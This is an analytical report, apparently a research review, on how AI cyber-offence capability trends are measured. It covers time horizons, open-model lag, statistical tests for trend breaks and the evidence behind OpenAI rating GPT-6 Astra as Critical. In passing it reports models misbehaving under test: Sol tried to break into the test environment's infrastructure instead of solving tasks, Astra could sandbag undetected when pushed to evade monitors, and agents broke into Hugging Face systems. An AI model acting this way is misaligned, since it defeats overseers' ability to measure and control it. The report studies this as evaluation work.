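A related objection is that Cybench's human times come from the fastest teams in a competition, not from typical experts. When a reader raised this, Peters agreed and added that these times had also anchored the estimates for other CTFs. Peters thought this could explain much of why the six-minute cyber horizon was only about a tenth of METR's software horizon at the time.

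Using winners' times makes a model look less capable, because hard tasks are listed as short ones. In Peters' data, winners' times influenced the CTFs but not the very short exercises, which may have compressed the upper end of the scale and made growth look slower than it was.

METR's own times, by contrast, are probably too long. METR says its contractors take longer than professionals would in their day-to-day jobs because they have less background knowledge for each task. Its two-hour tasks are closer to two hours of work for a new employee than for someone who knows the system. Averaging only the successful attempts may partly offset this, since the people who gave up might have needed much longer.

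Even correct human times are an inexact guide to how difficult a task is for a model. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. This variation makes each model's curve less certain, but it needn't bias the trend unless the mix of tasks changes with task length.

### Too few long tasks

As models improve, their time horizons approach the length of the longest tasks in a suite, where there are the fewest results. In the first cyber study, tasks longer than about ten minutes were already scarce. AISI's longest horizons are based on six tasks, and METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

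Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an example from METR's software series. Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Those two estimates alone would imply a doubling time of two months, but the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 4.2 months, that range covers about 15 months of progress. Cotra, who works at METR, added that the human times for the longest tasks were more often guesses.

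Fitting a line to many models reduces this problem because errors in different models partly cancel out. It helps less with the most recent part of the trend, where the leading models' scores all depend on the same few long tasks. Models at the end of the line also affect the slope more than those in the middle.

Excluding the latest models from the fit avoids unreliable measurements but leaves the trend out of date. The lasting solution is to add longer tasks, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged after most of the original tasks turned out to take people eight hours or less. The November update added longer tasks, but the human times for many of them are estimates, which somewhat lowers the quality of the baselines.

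### How the budget changes the trend

Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it had a budget of ten million tokens per task instead of two million, according to The Decoder. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, the same increase would take ten months of progress.

Some of that gain may not have come from the budget. AgentLab's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* says that the researchers reran only the tasks the model had failed. The model therefore got a second attempt at those tasks, which would probably have raised its score even with the same budget, and it could not lose credit for the tasks it had already solved. Running every task again with ten million tokens would have given a cleaner comparison.

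If a larger budget multiplied every model's horizon by the same factor, the doubling time would not change. But newer models usually gain more from extra tokens, so a small fixed budget tends to make growth look slower than it is. Lyptus' researchers drew the same conclusion and said they were probably underestimating the rate of progress.

AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens keeps its horizons measurable, but it also means the trend measures what models can do on a small budget with a simple scaffold. That is useful to know, though a well-funded attacker could do considerably more than the trend shows.

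Giving only the newest model a large token budget would be the opposite mistake and would exaggerate growth. The 10.5-hour figure therefore doesn't belong in a trend where every other model had two million tokens.

### Measuring progress as a lag

Researchers also measure how many months a model lags behind the leading models. They find the earliest leading model that performed about as well on the same tests and count the months between the two release dates. This method doesn't need human completion times, so it avoids the arguments about baselines.

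Most published estimates of the lag compare open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. Anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and the developer can't recall it after release. The lag is therefore a rough estimate of how long defenders have before attackers can get today's best capabilities without restrictions.

In July 2026, AISI put open models' lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The figures of 4 and 7 months are GLM-5.2's lags on the narrow suite and the cyber range The Last Ones.

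That headline fits the best open model better than it fits the runner-up, DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow suite, but on the range it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not a leading cyber model even then. V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on the range.

Two other groups found similar lags. Lyptus estimated 5.7 months for GLM-5. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the newer GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on its cyber index. In May, Epoch AI had found an average lag of only four months for general capabilities. Open models may therefore be further behind in cyber than in general capabilities, although the two figures cover different months.

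Epoch AI's October figure is at the upper end of AISI's range, but this doesn't show that the gap widened over the summer, because the two groups used different tests and compared different models.

*How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks make the gap look almost half its true size. If that also applies to cyber, it affects an index that includes public benchmarks more than it affects AISI's private tests. The article also points out that the gap may look too large, because researchers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their tests private, and a faulty setup can lower the scores. AISI used outside hosts too, and thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

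### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

A lag can change with a single release. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST reported that it finished one run in ten on The Last Ones and averaged 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Opus 4.6, from February, had averaged 16 steps, and Mythos Preview, from April, had averaged 22. By that measure, the July model was roughly three to five months behind.

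The result on exploit development looked worse. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but never managed to run its own code through any of the 41 flaws, whereas the leading models did so for 20 on average. A lag calculated from the overall score would not have shown this difference.

NIST also placed the models on a single scale, on which 400 points represent a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task would have a 91% chance if it gained 400 points. Such a scale can combine different benchmarks, but Kimi K3's position came from ExploitBench alone, so it was less certain than the other models' positions.

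By December, Moonshot AI had a stronger model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new ranges with stronger security measures. Mythos 5 came out in June 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, but Moonshot AI didn't publish the weights until November. The lag is therefore four months if measured to Kimi K3.1 Pro's release, or five if measured to when anyone could download it. AISI concluded that the gap "has broadly held".

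The match between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 rests on few runs. On a small corporate network called Doing Life, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos in two (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos came close. The 95% intervals for the first comparison are about 11–60% for Kimi and 6–51% for Mythos, so the models could be equally good or quite far apart. Their similar results on several ranges make a close match more likely, but aren't enough to estimate the lag to the nearest month.

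A steady lag in months can also mean a growing gap in ability. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a model five months behind has a bit less than half the leader's horizon. The gap is about half an hour when the leader's horizon is one hour, and more than ten hours when the leader's horizon is 20 hours.

The lag also grows between releases of open models. If a new open model is four months behind and nobody releases a better open one for three months, open models will then be seven months behind. Lags measured just after a major open release therefore tend to be smaller than the average over a year.

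Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete Zero Energy, the range that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have solved. Nobody can measure how far open-weight models lag at that level until one of them solves the range too. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to gain the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027.

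## Telling a trend break from noise or an ordinary gain

A doubling time predicts roughly how well the next leading model will do. A score far above the prediction has four possible explanations, one of which is that progress has sped up.

### Four readings of a high score

A score above the trend line has four possible explanations. Part of the score may be luck, with the model's true ability close to the prediction. The score may reflect an ordinary gain, because models never fall exactly on a trend line and some will land above it. Progress may jump once and then continue at the old pace from a higher level. Or progress may speed up and stay faster from then on. Only the last two count as trend breaks.

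Suppose the best models' time horizon has been doubling every five months, and the trend predicts two hours for a model released today. Tests put the model at four hours. The four readings imply different things about this model and the ones that follow it:

| Reading | This model's true horizon | Best new model in five months | Best new model in ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
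| Ordinary gain | 4 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| Single jump | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
| Lasting faster pace (doubling every 2.5 months) | 4 hours | 16 hours | 64 hours |

Testers can check for luck by retesting the same model on both old and new tasks. This is especially important for record scores, because the top-scoring model is more likely than the others to have been lucky.

To rule out an ordinary gain, they need to know how far models usually stray from the line. The textbook tool is a prediction interval, which gives the range where the next model should fall if the trend continues:

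prediction ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S)

Here s is the typical distance of earlier models from the line, n is the number of earlier models, x is the new model's release date, x̄ is the average of the earlier release dates, and S is the sum of the squared gaps between those dates and x̄. The multiplier t is larger when there are few earlier models.

The four invented models from the previous section were released six months apart and had horizons of 10, 20, 60 and 120 minutes. They lie very close to their trend line, which predicts a horizon of 4.9 hours for a fifth model released six months later. The 95% prediction interval still runs from 2 hours to almost 12, because four models are too few to determine the line precisely. The fifth model would have to be more than six months ahead of the trend to exceed the interval.

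One model's result, even far outside the interval, isn't enough to tell a single jump from a lasting faster pace, because either could produce it. Telling them apart requires results from later models, spread over time. If each model's horizon has a standard error of half a doubling, two models would have to come out about seven and a half months apart before a doubling time of 2.5 months differed from one of 4.7 months by two standard errors. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out 16 days apart, which is too close for this comparison.

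### Jumps that come from the scoring

Some sudden leaps come from the way testers score a task, as *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues. Researchers had reported "emergent" abilities, which seemed absent from smaller language models and then appeared abruptly in larger ones. The paper found that more than 92% of those reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two scores. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the right option first.

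They then rescored arithmetic problems that models in the GPT-3 family had answered. When they measured how much of each answer was wrong, the abrupt leap turned into steady improvement. They also showed that rare successes may not show up in a small test.

Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper that popularised the term "emergent abilities", replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023) that the strict score is often the one people care about. For example, someone who asks for a sum wants the right answer, not a nearly right one. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that on some tasks, even with gradual scores, models did no better than guessing until their general skill at predicting text passed a certain point. Scoring can therefore explain many apparent leaps, but probably not all of them.

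The same effect is strong in a long attack. If the 32 steps of a range were independent and equally hard, and any failure ended the run, steady improvement on each step would have these results:

| Success per step | Runs that complete all 32 steps | Average steps completed | Runs needed per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 9 | 29 |
| 95% | 19% | 15 | 5 |
| 98% | 52% | 23 | 2 |

This simple model can reproduce much of what AISI saw on The Last Ones in April. Claude Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps corresponds to a success rate of about 95.3% per step, and Mythos Preview's average of 22 to about 97.6%. At those rates, they would finish about 21% and 46% of their runs. Opus 4.6 would have had roughly a one-in-eleven chance of never finishing in ten runs, and three finishes for Mythos Preview would be unsurprising. This rough check shows that a first completion doesn't require a large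 increase in underlying skill.

The leap in completions may still matter a great deal, because many of the worst outcomes, such as taking over a whole network, require the attacker to finish. In the table, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 98% cuts the runs needed per success from 29 to 2, which could make an impractical attack routine. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is about whether people could have predicted the leap, which they could have done with success rates for each step.

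Time horizons avoid much of this problem because they combine many tasks of different lengths, but they can exaggerate gains near the ceiling of a test. Suppose a model makes 30 attempts at ten-hour tasks, and these results alone determine its horizon. With the curve from the previous section's example (b = 0.7), 27 successes would give an 80% horizon of about 22 hours, and 29 would give about 71 hours. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, two extra successes would therefore look like almost eight months of progress. In a real fit, results on shorter tasks would limit this effect but couldn't remove it.

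### Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compares jumps in very different technologies by measuring how many years each jump puts a technology ahead of its earlier trend. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example in which a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so AI Impacts calls it a 95-year discontinuity.

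The same arithmetic works in months for AI. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a fourfold increase should take 9.4 months. A new model with four times the horizon of the leading model released five months earlier would therefore be a jump of 4.4 months ahead of the trend.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, applied the measure to 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives. Twenty of them had at least one jump of ten years or more. The researchers deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they describe their results as a loose upper limit on how common such jumps are across technologies.

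The size of a jump depends on the curve researchers fit to the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster. The method also has no formula for error, so a researcher judges whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure. Only 20 of the 88 jumps passed that test, and most of the apparent jumps came from trends that were too sparse or irregular to predict anything well.

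Progress sped up after some of the jumps. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987, when it jumped by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. The annual increase in the land speed record went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour soon after the first jet-powered car, although no record was ten years ahead of the overall trend. A jump and a change of pace can therefore occur separately, so researchers have to test for each.

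AI Impacts usually waits for two surprising data points in a row before it assumes a new, faster trend. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 don't clearly meet that standard. GPT-5.5 came out just after Mythos Preview and performed similarly on AISI's tests, so its result is more like a second measurement of the same advance than a second jump.

### Looking for a bend in general capability

Epoch AI has tested for a change of pace in its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for general ability. In its first analysis, it used the 17 models that had set a new record, out of 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025. For each of 5,000 possible dates for a bend in the trend, it fitted two straight lines that met on that date. It then chose the date that gave the smallest errors.

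The best-fitting date for the bend was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, 1.85 times as fast (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1). Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI also compared the fits on two standard measures that penalise extra complexity. The bend scored better on both, and did so in 90% and about 80% of resampled datasets respectively.

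The date of the acceleration was much less certain than the acceleration itself, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI also hadn't compared the bend with smooth exponential growth, which could have explained the same data without a sudden change.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) addressed that weakness by comparing eight possible curves, including straight lines, a bend and several kinds of smooth acceleration. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, measured how well it predicted the next six months, then added another AI model to the data and repeated the process. This is a better test than looking for the closest fit, because a flexible curve can match old data and still predict badly.

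Three of the four capability measures showed an acceleration. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models made a single jump and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the exact growth rate. The three measures also lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, so the acceleration may not extend to other kinds of work.

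This result may also explain why the first analysis put the bend several months before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A fit with two lines that have to meet can't show a jump, so if progress jumps and then speeds up, the fit puts the bend earlier. The trend lines in Epoch AI's September 2026 update, extended backwards, cross about seven months before the first reasoning models.

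Epoch AI had more than a year of later models to draw on when it concluded that reasoning models had brought both a jump and a faster pace of improvement. In late 2024, nobody could have distinguished a jump from a faster pace with the same confidence.

### Anthropic's test of Mythos Preview

Anthropic included a similar test in its system card for Mythos Preview. It was looking for signs that AI was speeding up AI research, so the test covers general capability and provides little evidence about cyber attacks specifically. The company built its own version of Epoch AI's index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It then fitted one line to its earlier record-setting models and another to its recent ones, and divided the recent slope by the earlier one.

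The ratio of the recent pace of improvement to the earlier pace was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three preceding models Anthropic used as the start of the recent period. An invented example shows how the choice of starting model can change the ratio even when the scores stay the same. Suppose a company releases models at regular intervals and each gains 5 points, until the newest gains 10. The ratio is 2 if the recent period starts at the model just before the newest, 1.5 if it starts one model earlier, and 1.33 if it starts two models earlier.

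A single jump also steepens the recent line, even if growth slows afterward, so the ratio can't show that a faster pace will last. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the trend will continue with later models. It checked the result by removing groups of models and benchmarks. It also recalculated the index as it would have looked at each earlier release, to see whether every new model had looked like a break at the time. This second check is sensible because a test that flags every release as a break can't distinguish a real one from an ordinary gain.

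Anthropic considers its choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty. Most of them were too easy for Mythos Preview, which left the model's position on the index poorly defined.

The test also can't show why the pace changed. Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human research, based on interviews with the people involved, but it hasn't published the details. Outsiders can therefore assess the evidence for an acceleration much better than they can assess Anthropic's explanation of it.

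### The spring of 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. AISI's first report described "continued improvement" on single cyber tasks and "significant improvement" on multi-step attacks, where an early checkpoint was the first model to finish The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April.

In May, AISI compared both models with its forecasts for cyber time horizons. Both models were well above the trend it had estimated in November and the faster one from February. The February comparison matters more because AISI already knew that the November estimate was too slow.

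AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. The models' near-perfect scores on the six longest tasks made the upper ends of their error ranges very high. The case that a model has beaten the trend depends on the lower end, so a high upper end doesn't weaken it. But a high upper end does make the size of the model's lead over the trend very uncertain, and nobody can work out a new growth rate without a reliable estimate of that lead.

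Luck in individual runs is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since models from two companies exceeded the trend on a suite of 70 or more tasks. But both results depended on the same six long tasks, so anything odd about those tasks could have inflated both scores.

By May AISI had also tested the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The checkpoint finished both ranges, which adds evidence of a real gain, though its higher completion rate on The Last Ones could be luck. AISI pointed out that capability can jump without a new model release. This makes the trend harder to measure, because researchers have to decide which checkpoint represents the model and which date to give it.

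### The sceptics and the replies

*How good is Mythos?*, a blog post from early May, argued that Mythos Preview was roughly on trend. It compared the model with forecasts from older models' scores on several public and government cyber tests, then pooled the results. In June, Epoch AI reached a very different conclusion using its cyber index, in which the best scores had risen in a straight line since early 2025. The estimates of how far ahead of trend the models were are:

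| Source | Ability | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How good is Mythos?* | Cyber | 0.75 months (90th percentile 2.6) | 1.4 months (90th percentile 4.8) |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | 7 months (90% interval 3 to 13) | 3 months (90% interval 1 to 5) |
| *How good is Mythos?*, using Epoch AI's index | General | About 1 month (−1 to 3.7) | Not given |
| *How good is Mythos?*, using Anthropic's index and models | General | 5 to 7 months | Not given |

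According to the blog post, Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones in its best run. This is a good reason not to treat the first completion as proof of a leap, for the same reason as in the calculation with independent steps. It is weaker evidence about average performance, since a best run is partly luck, and finishing is still just as important in practice.

The post's main evidence came from CyberGym, a benchmark in which models try to reproduce known flaws in real software. Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, almost exactly on the trend line, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym was already close to its practical ceiling, partly because the instructions didn't make clear enough that models had to use one particular flaw. If so, a score on the trend line is weak evidence that the model's ability was on trend.

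Another argument was that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI replied that many of the comparisons had used either the early Mythos Preview checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5, or tests on which both models scored near the maximum. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much better at developing exploits. Even a tie wouldn't show that either model was on trend, because both could have been ahead of it.

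The two cyber estimates also used different evidence. The blog post appeared before AISI published the newer checkpoint's results, and it left out measures without enough older data for a trend, such as how often models finish a range. Epoch AI could include two harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from these benchmarks, along with AISI's ranges and an Anthropic-designed test of attacks on digital contracts. The seven-month figure is therefore sensitive to the choice of benchmarks, but harder tests were needed to see any large difference.

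The blog post's objection to Anthropic's test is persuasive for general capability. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview only with its own earlier models, some of which had trailed other companies' best. A company that catches up will look as if it has accelerated even if the industry has not. Including other companies' models cut the lead from 5–7 months to 1–2 months.

The post also questioned the dates. It counted other models from their general release, but Mythos Preview from its announcement to a limited group of partners. Using the general release date would have reduced its lead by one month for each month between the announcement and general release. That date would be the right one for judging when ordinary attackers could use the model. The date each model was finished would be better for measuring how fast developers are progressing, but companies rarely disclose it.

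Evidence from real software didn't settle whether there had been a trend break. Epoch AI counted serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations and found that they exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, so much of the increase may have come from spending. The widely used program curl offers a better comparison because its developers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

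Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in developing exploits, while its advantage in finding flaws was less certain. The evidence supports this conclusion better than it supports a leap in every cyber skill or no leap at all. The estimate of seven months ahead of trend is probably too precise, but even the lower end of its interval is three months ahead.

### What later results added

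If the spring results had marked a lasting increase in the pace of progress, the next models should have risen further above the old trend. Anthropic's next releases showed little sign of this. In late May, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 followed in June with what Epoch AI called modest improvements on cyber benchmarks. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, for example, the success rate rose from 29.2% to 36.7%. These results fit a single jump better than a lasting increase in pace, but two months is too short to rule out either.

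In its mid-2026 study of token budgets, AISI found that time horizons for models released over the previous year rose about 60% faster with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. If the doubling time were 4.7 months with the smaller budget, it would be about 2.9 months with the larger one. A model that is roughly on trend could therefore look far ahead of it if a reader compares its score at the larger budget with a forecast based on the smaller one.

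AISI used the same small token budget for all the models in its May comparison, so extra tokens can't explain the lead of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But a fixed limit also works like an all-or-nothing score. If an older model needs three million tokens for a task and a newer one needs two million, a limit between the two means the older model fails and the newer one succeeds, even though the gain in efficiency is moderate.

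Epoch AI's September update found no second acceleration in general capability. Since the first reasoning models, the record score had risen in a straight line by 14 points a year. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April against a predicted 160.1, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June against a predicted 162.0. Both scores were well inside the 90% prediction interval, but the line was fitted partly to them, which made a close match more likely. Mythos Preview was not among the record-setting models in the series.

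The width of that interval shows how hard it is to detect a break from one model. The trend was based on 13 record-setting models and a large collection of benchmarks, far more evidence than any cyber trend has, but a model released in late April would still have needed to be almost four months ahead of it to fall above the interval.

Cyber results rose sharply again in the autumn, when GPT-6 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range, but that range is too new to have an earlier trend. Irregular's long scenarios allow a slightly longer comparison. GPT-6 Astra scored 59% on them, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Sol had scored no higher than Mythos Preview did in April, so these results suggest that progress comes in uneven steps, though Irregular may have changed the scenarios between tests. Testing several more leading models on the same tasks with the same budget would show whether overall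 progress has sped up.

Some evidence suggests a lasting change at one company. According to the website Globaia, METR estimated on 5 November that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. The estimate concerns AI development in general and draws partly on Anthropic's own version of the capability index, so it does not independently confirm a faster cyber trend. METR said that the public had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

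## How the evidence was used to declare a threshold crossed

A developer can declare that a model has crossed a threshold without knowing whether progress has sped up. OpenAI has made two such decisions about cyber attack capability. In February 2026 it treated a model as High for the first time, and on 1 September it placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical. It published far more evidence for the second decision than for the first, and in December AISI added the results of its own test.

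### The High decision

OpenAI's models scored 27% on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges in August 2025 and 76% in November. By the end of the year, the company was planning as though each new model could reach High capability. It later described the February model as the first that it "treated as High capability in cybersecurity".

Saying that a model was "treated as" High is a weaker claim than saying it "reached" High. February may be when OpenAI became cautious, and a model may have met the definition earlier or later. The CTF scores can't be used to find a better date, because the definition of High concerns the scale of real operations. But the scores had risen 49 percentage points in three months and were close to the test's maximum, which was a good reason to prepare the safeguards early.

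### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

When OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, it had spent only a few days on internal tests and expert assessments. On 1 September, it made the stronger claim that Astra "meets" the threshold.

Astra could qualify as Critical by meeting either of two conditions. The exploit condition requires building zero-day exploits for many hardened systems without human intervention. The attack condition requires planning and completing a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

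OpenAI's one-sentence summary of the rating is looser than the exploit condition. According to OpenAI, Astra can discover new flaws in a wide range of well-defended products and work out how to attack them "without a person guiding each step", provided it has "the right tools and access". Astra could fit that description even if a person chose the targets and stepped in occasionally, but it would not then be working "without human intervention", as the condition requires. The summary also leaves out the requirement that the exploits cover every level of severity. It may be a plain-language version for the public, but readers should compare the evidence with the condition itself.

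OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after declaring it Critical, and published its *Safety overview* (2026) with the launch. The company had concluded that its new safeguards were sufficient, and it limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

Many of the precautions came before the declaration. During an earlier cyber test, AI agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI responded by pausing some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It delayed one large training run until 28 August, when the new security requirements were in place. The date of a declaration may therefore partly reflect how long a company needed to prepare, so it is poor evidence of how fast capability is growing.

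OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusal rates are relevant to whether the release was safe, but not to whether Astra had reached Critical, because that threshold is about what a model can do.

### Exploit benchmarks

GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5% on ExploitBench, the test of exploits for known flaws in Chrome's V8. Astra scored 100%, so the benchmark could not measure the full gap between the two models. OpenAI was also concerned about contamination.

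OpenAI therefore built a newer internal version of the benchmark from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. Sol scored 11.5% on it and Astra scored 39.0%, or 3.4 times as much. Astra's score on the older benchmark was only 1.3 times Sol's, so the newer version separates the two models much more clearly. OpenAI also reports that Astra managed to run its own code far more often than Sol while writing far fewer tokens.

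The commentary *GPT-6 Astra*, by noze, argues that the 100% shows that the test is exhausted, not that Astra's capability is unlimited. That is right, but the reason Astra scored so much lower on the newer version is less clear. Astra may have remembered some of the older flaws, or the newer ones may have been harder. The scoring may also have differed, since OpenAI's ExploitBench score pools the flags from five attempts at each flaw.

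A set of 20 flaws is small. If each model either always or never succeeded on a given flaw, the standard errors would be about 7 percentage points for Sol and 11 for Astra. The gap of 27.5 points would then be about twice its standard error. The comparison is probably more precise than this estimate implies, because both models attempted the same flaws.

Both versions of the benchmark cover a single program, V8, and start from flaws that people had already found, so they test only part of the exploit condition. Astra went further than the newer version required by discovering two unknown flaws and using them in an exploit. This is direct evidence that it can find flaws as well as exploit them, though only in V8.

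ExploitGym covers much more software. noze reports a score of 42.4% for Astra, while Claude Mythos Preview had succeeded on 17% of the tasks in Anthropic's tests. The two companies may have used different budgets and settings, so the size of Astra's lead is uncertain.

Cheating is an unlikely explanation for Astra's results. OpenAI gave Sol and Astra the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment where they could try to break into the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. Sol tried in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The test covers only one kind of shortcut, but it suggests that cheating would have inflated Sol's scores more than Astra's.

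### Tests on real products

OpenAI's most direct evidence for the exploit condition came from expert-led tests. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and used them together to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

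OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement how many other products the experts tried, how often Astra failed, or how much the experts helped. The amount of help matters because the condition rules out human intervention.

Irregular tested a much wider range of real products in FrontierCyber and long simulated attacks in CyScenarioBench. The last three rows show average success on Irregular's short, single-skill challenges.

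| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
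| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

The overall gain on FrontierCyber, 23 percentage points, is too large to be luck. If the 226 challenges were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points. Some challenges may not be independent because they involve related products, but this would have to increase the variance more than eightfold before the gain stopped being statistically significant. The gain on CyScenarioBench is weaker evidence about long attacks in general, because it comes from only ten scenarios.

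Irregular also describes several flaws that Astra found. One was in a widely used open-source database, including its latest release, and let an attacker run commands with the database's privileges. Another let a phone app change or delete text messages that it only had permission to read. Together with the browser and operating system in OpenAI's evidence, these results make it more plausible that Astra can attack "many" systems, although OpenAI has never said how many that is.

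Astra solved no Elite challenges, but there were too few of them for this to be strong evidence of a limit. Sol solved roughly 17% or less of the challenges at each of the other levels, so its 34 successes imply that those levels had at least about 195 challenges in total. The Elite level therefore had at most about 30. Even if there were 30 and Astra failed them all, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on such challenges would extend to 11%.

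Astra did better than Sol in every area where Sol had scored above zero except avoiding detection, where it was practically no better. This is the most important exception to the general improvement, because an attacker may care about staying hidden as much as any other ability in the table.

Astra's low scores warrant some caution. OpenAI found that the model could underperform on purpose without detection when pushed to evade its monitors. Astra had no such instruction in Irregular's tests, so this doesn't suggest that it held back there. But the finding does make failure on a test weaker evidence that a model of this kind lacks an ability.

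### AISI's test on Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the cyber range Zero Energy. SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, helped review its security design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range's purpose as testing whether models can find and exploit a way through a company network by themselves when nobody has planted one.

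The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, it has separate systems for managing accounts in the corporate, management and research parts of the network. Its defences include software that protects individual machines, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and a separate workstation for sensitive administrative work.

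Each model started on a machine that could reach the network, but it had no login details for the company's systems. It had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part and prove this by recovering the administrator's password in scrambled form. AISI gave it no help beyond this objective.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
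| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Headlines about five hours referred to that run, but the median is a better guide to how long the model usually takes. Some reports also contrasted the five hours with the five months that AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares solving a test with building one, and doesn't show how long human attackers would take.

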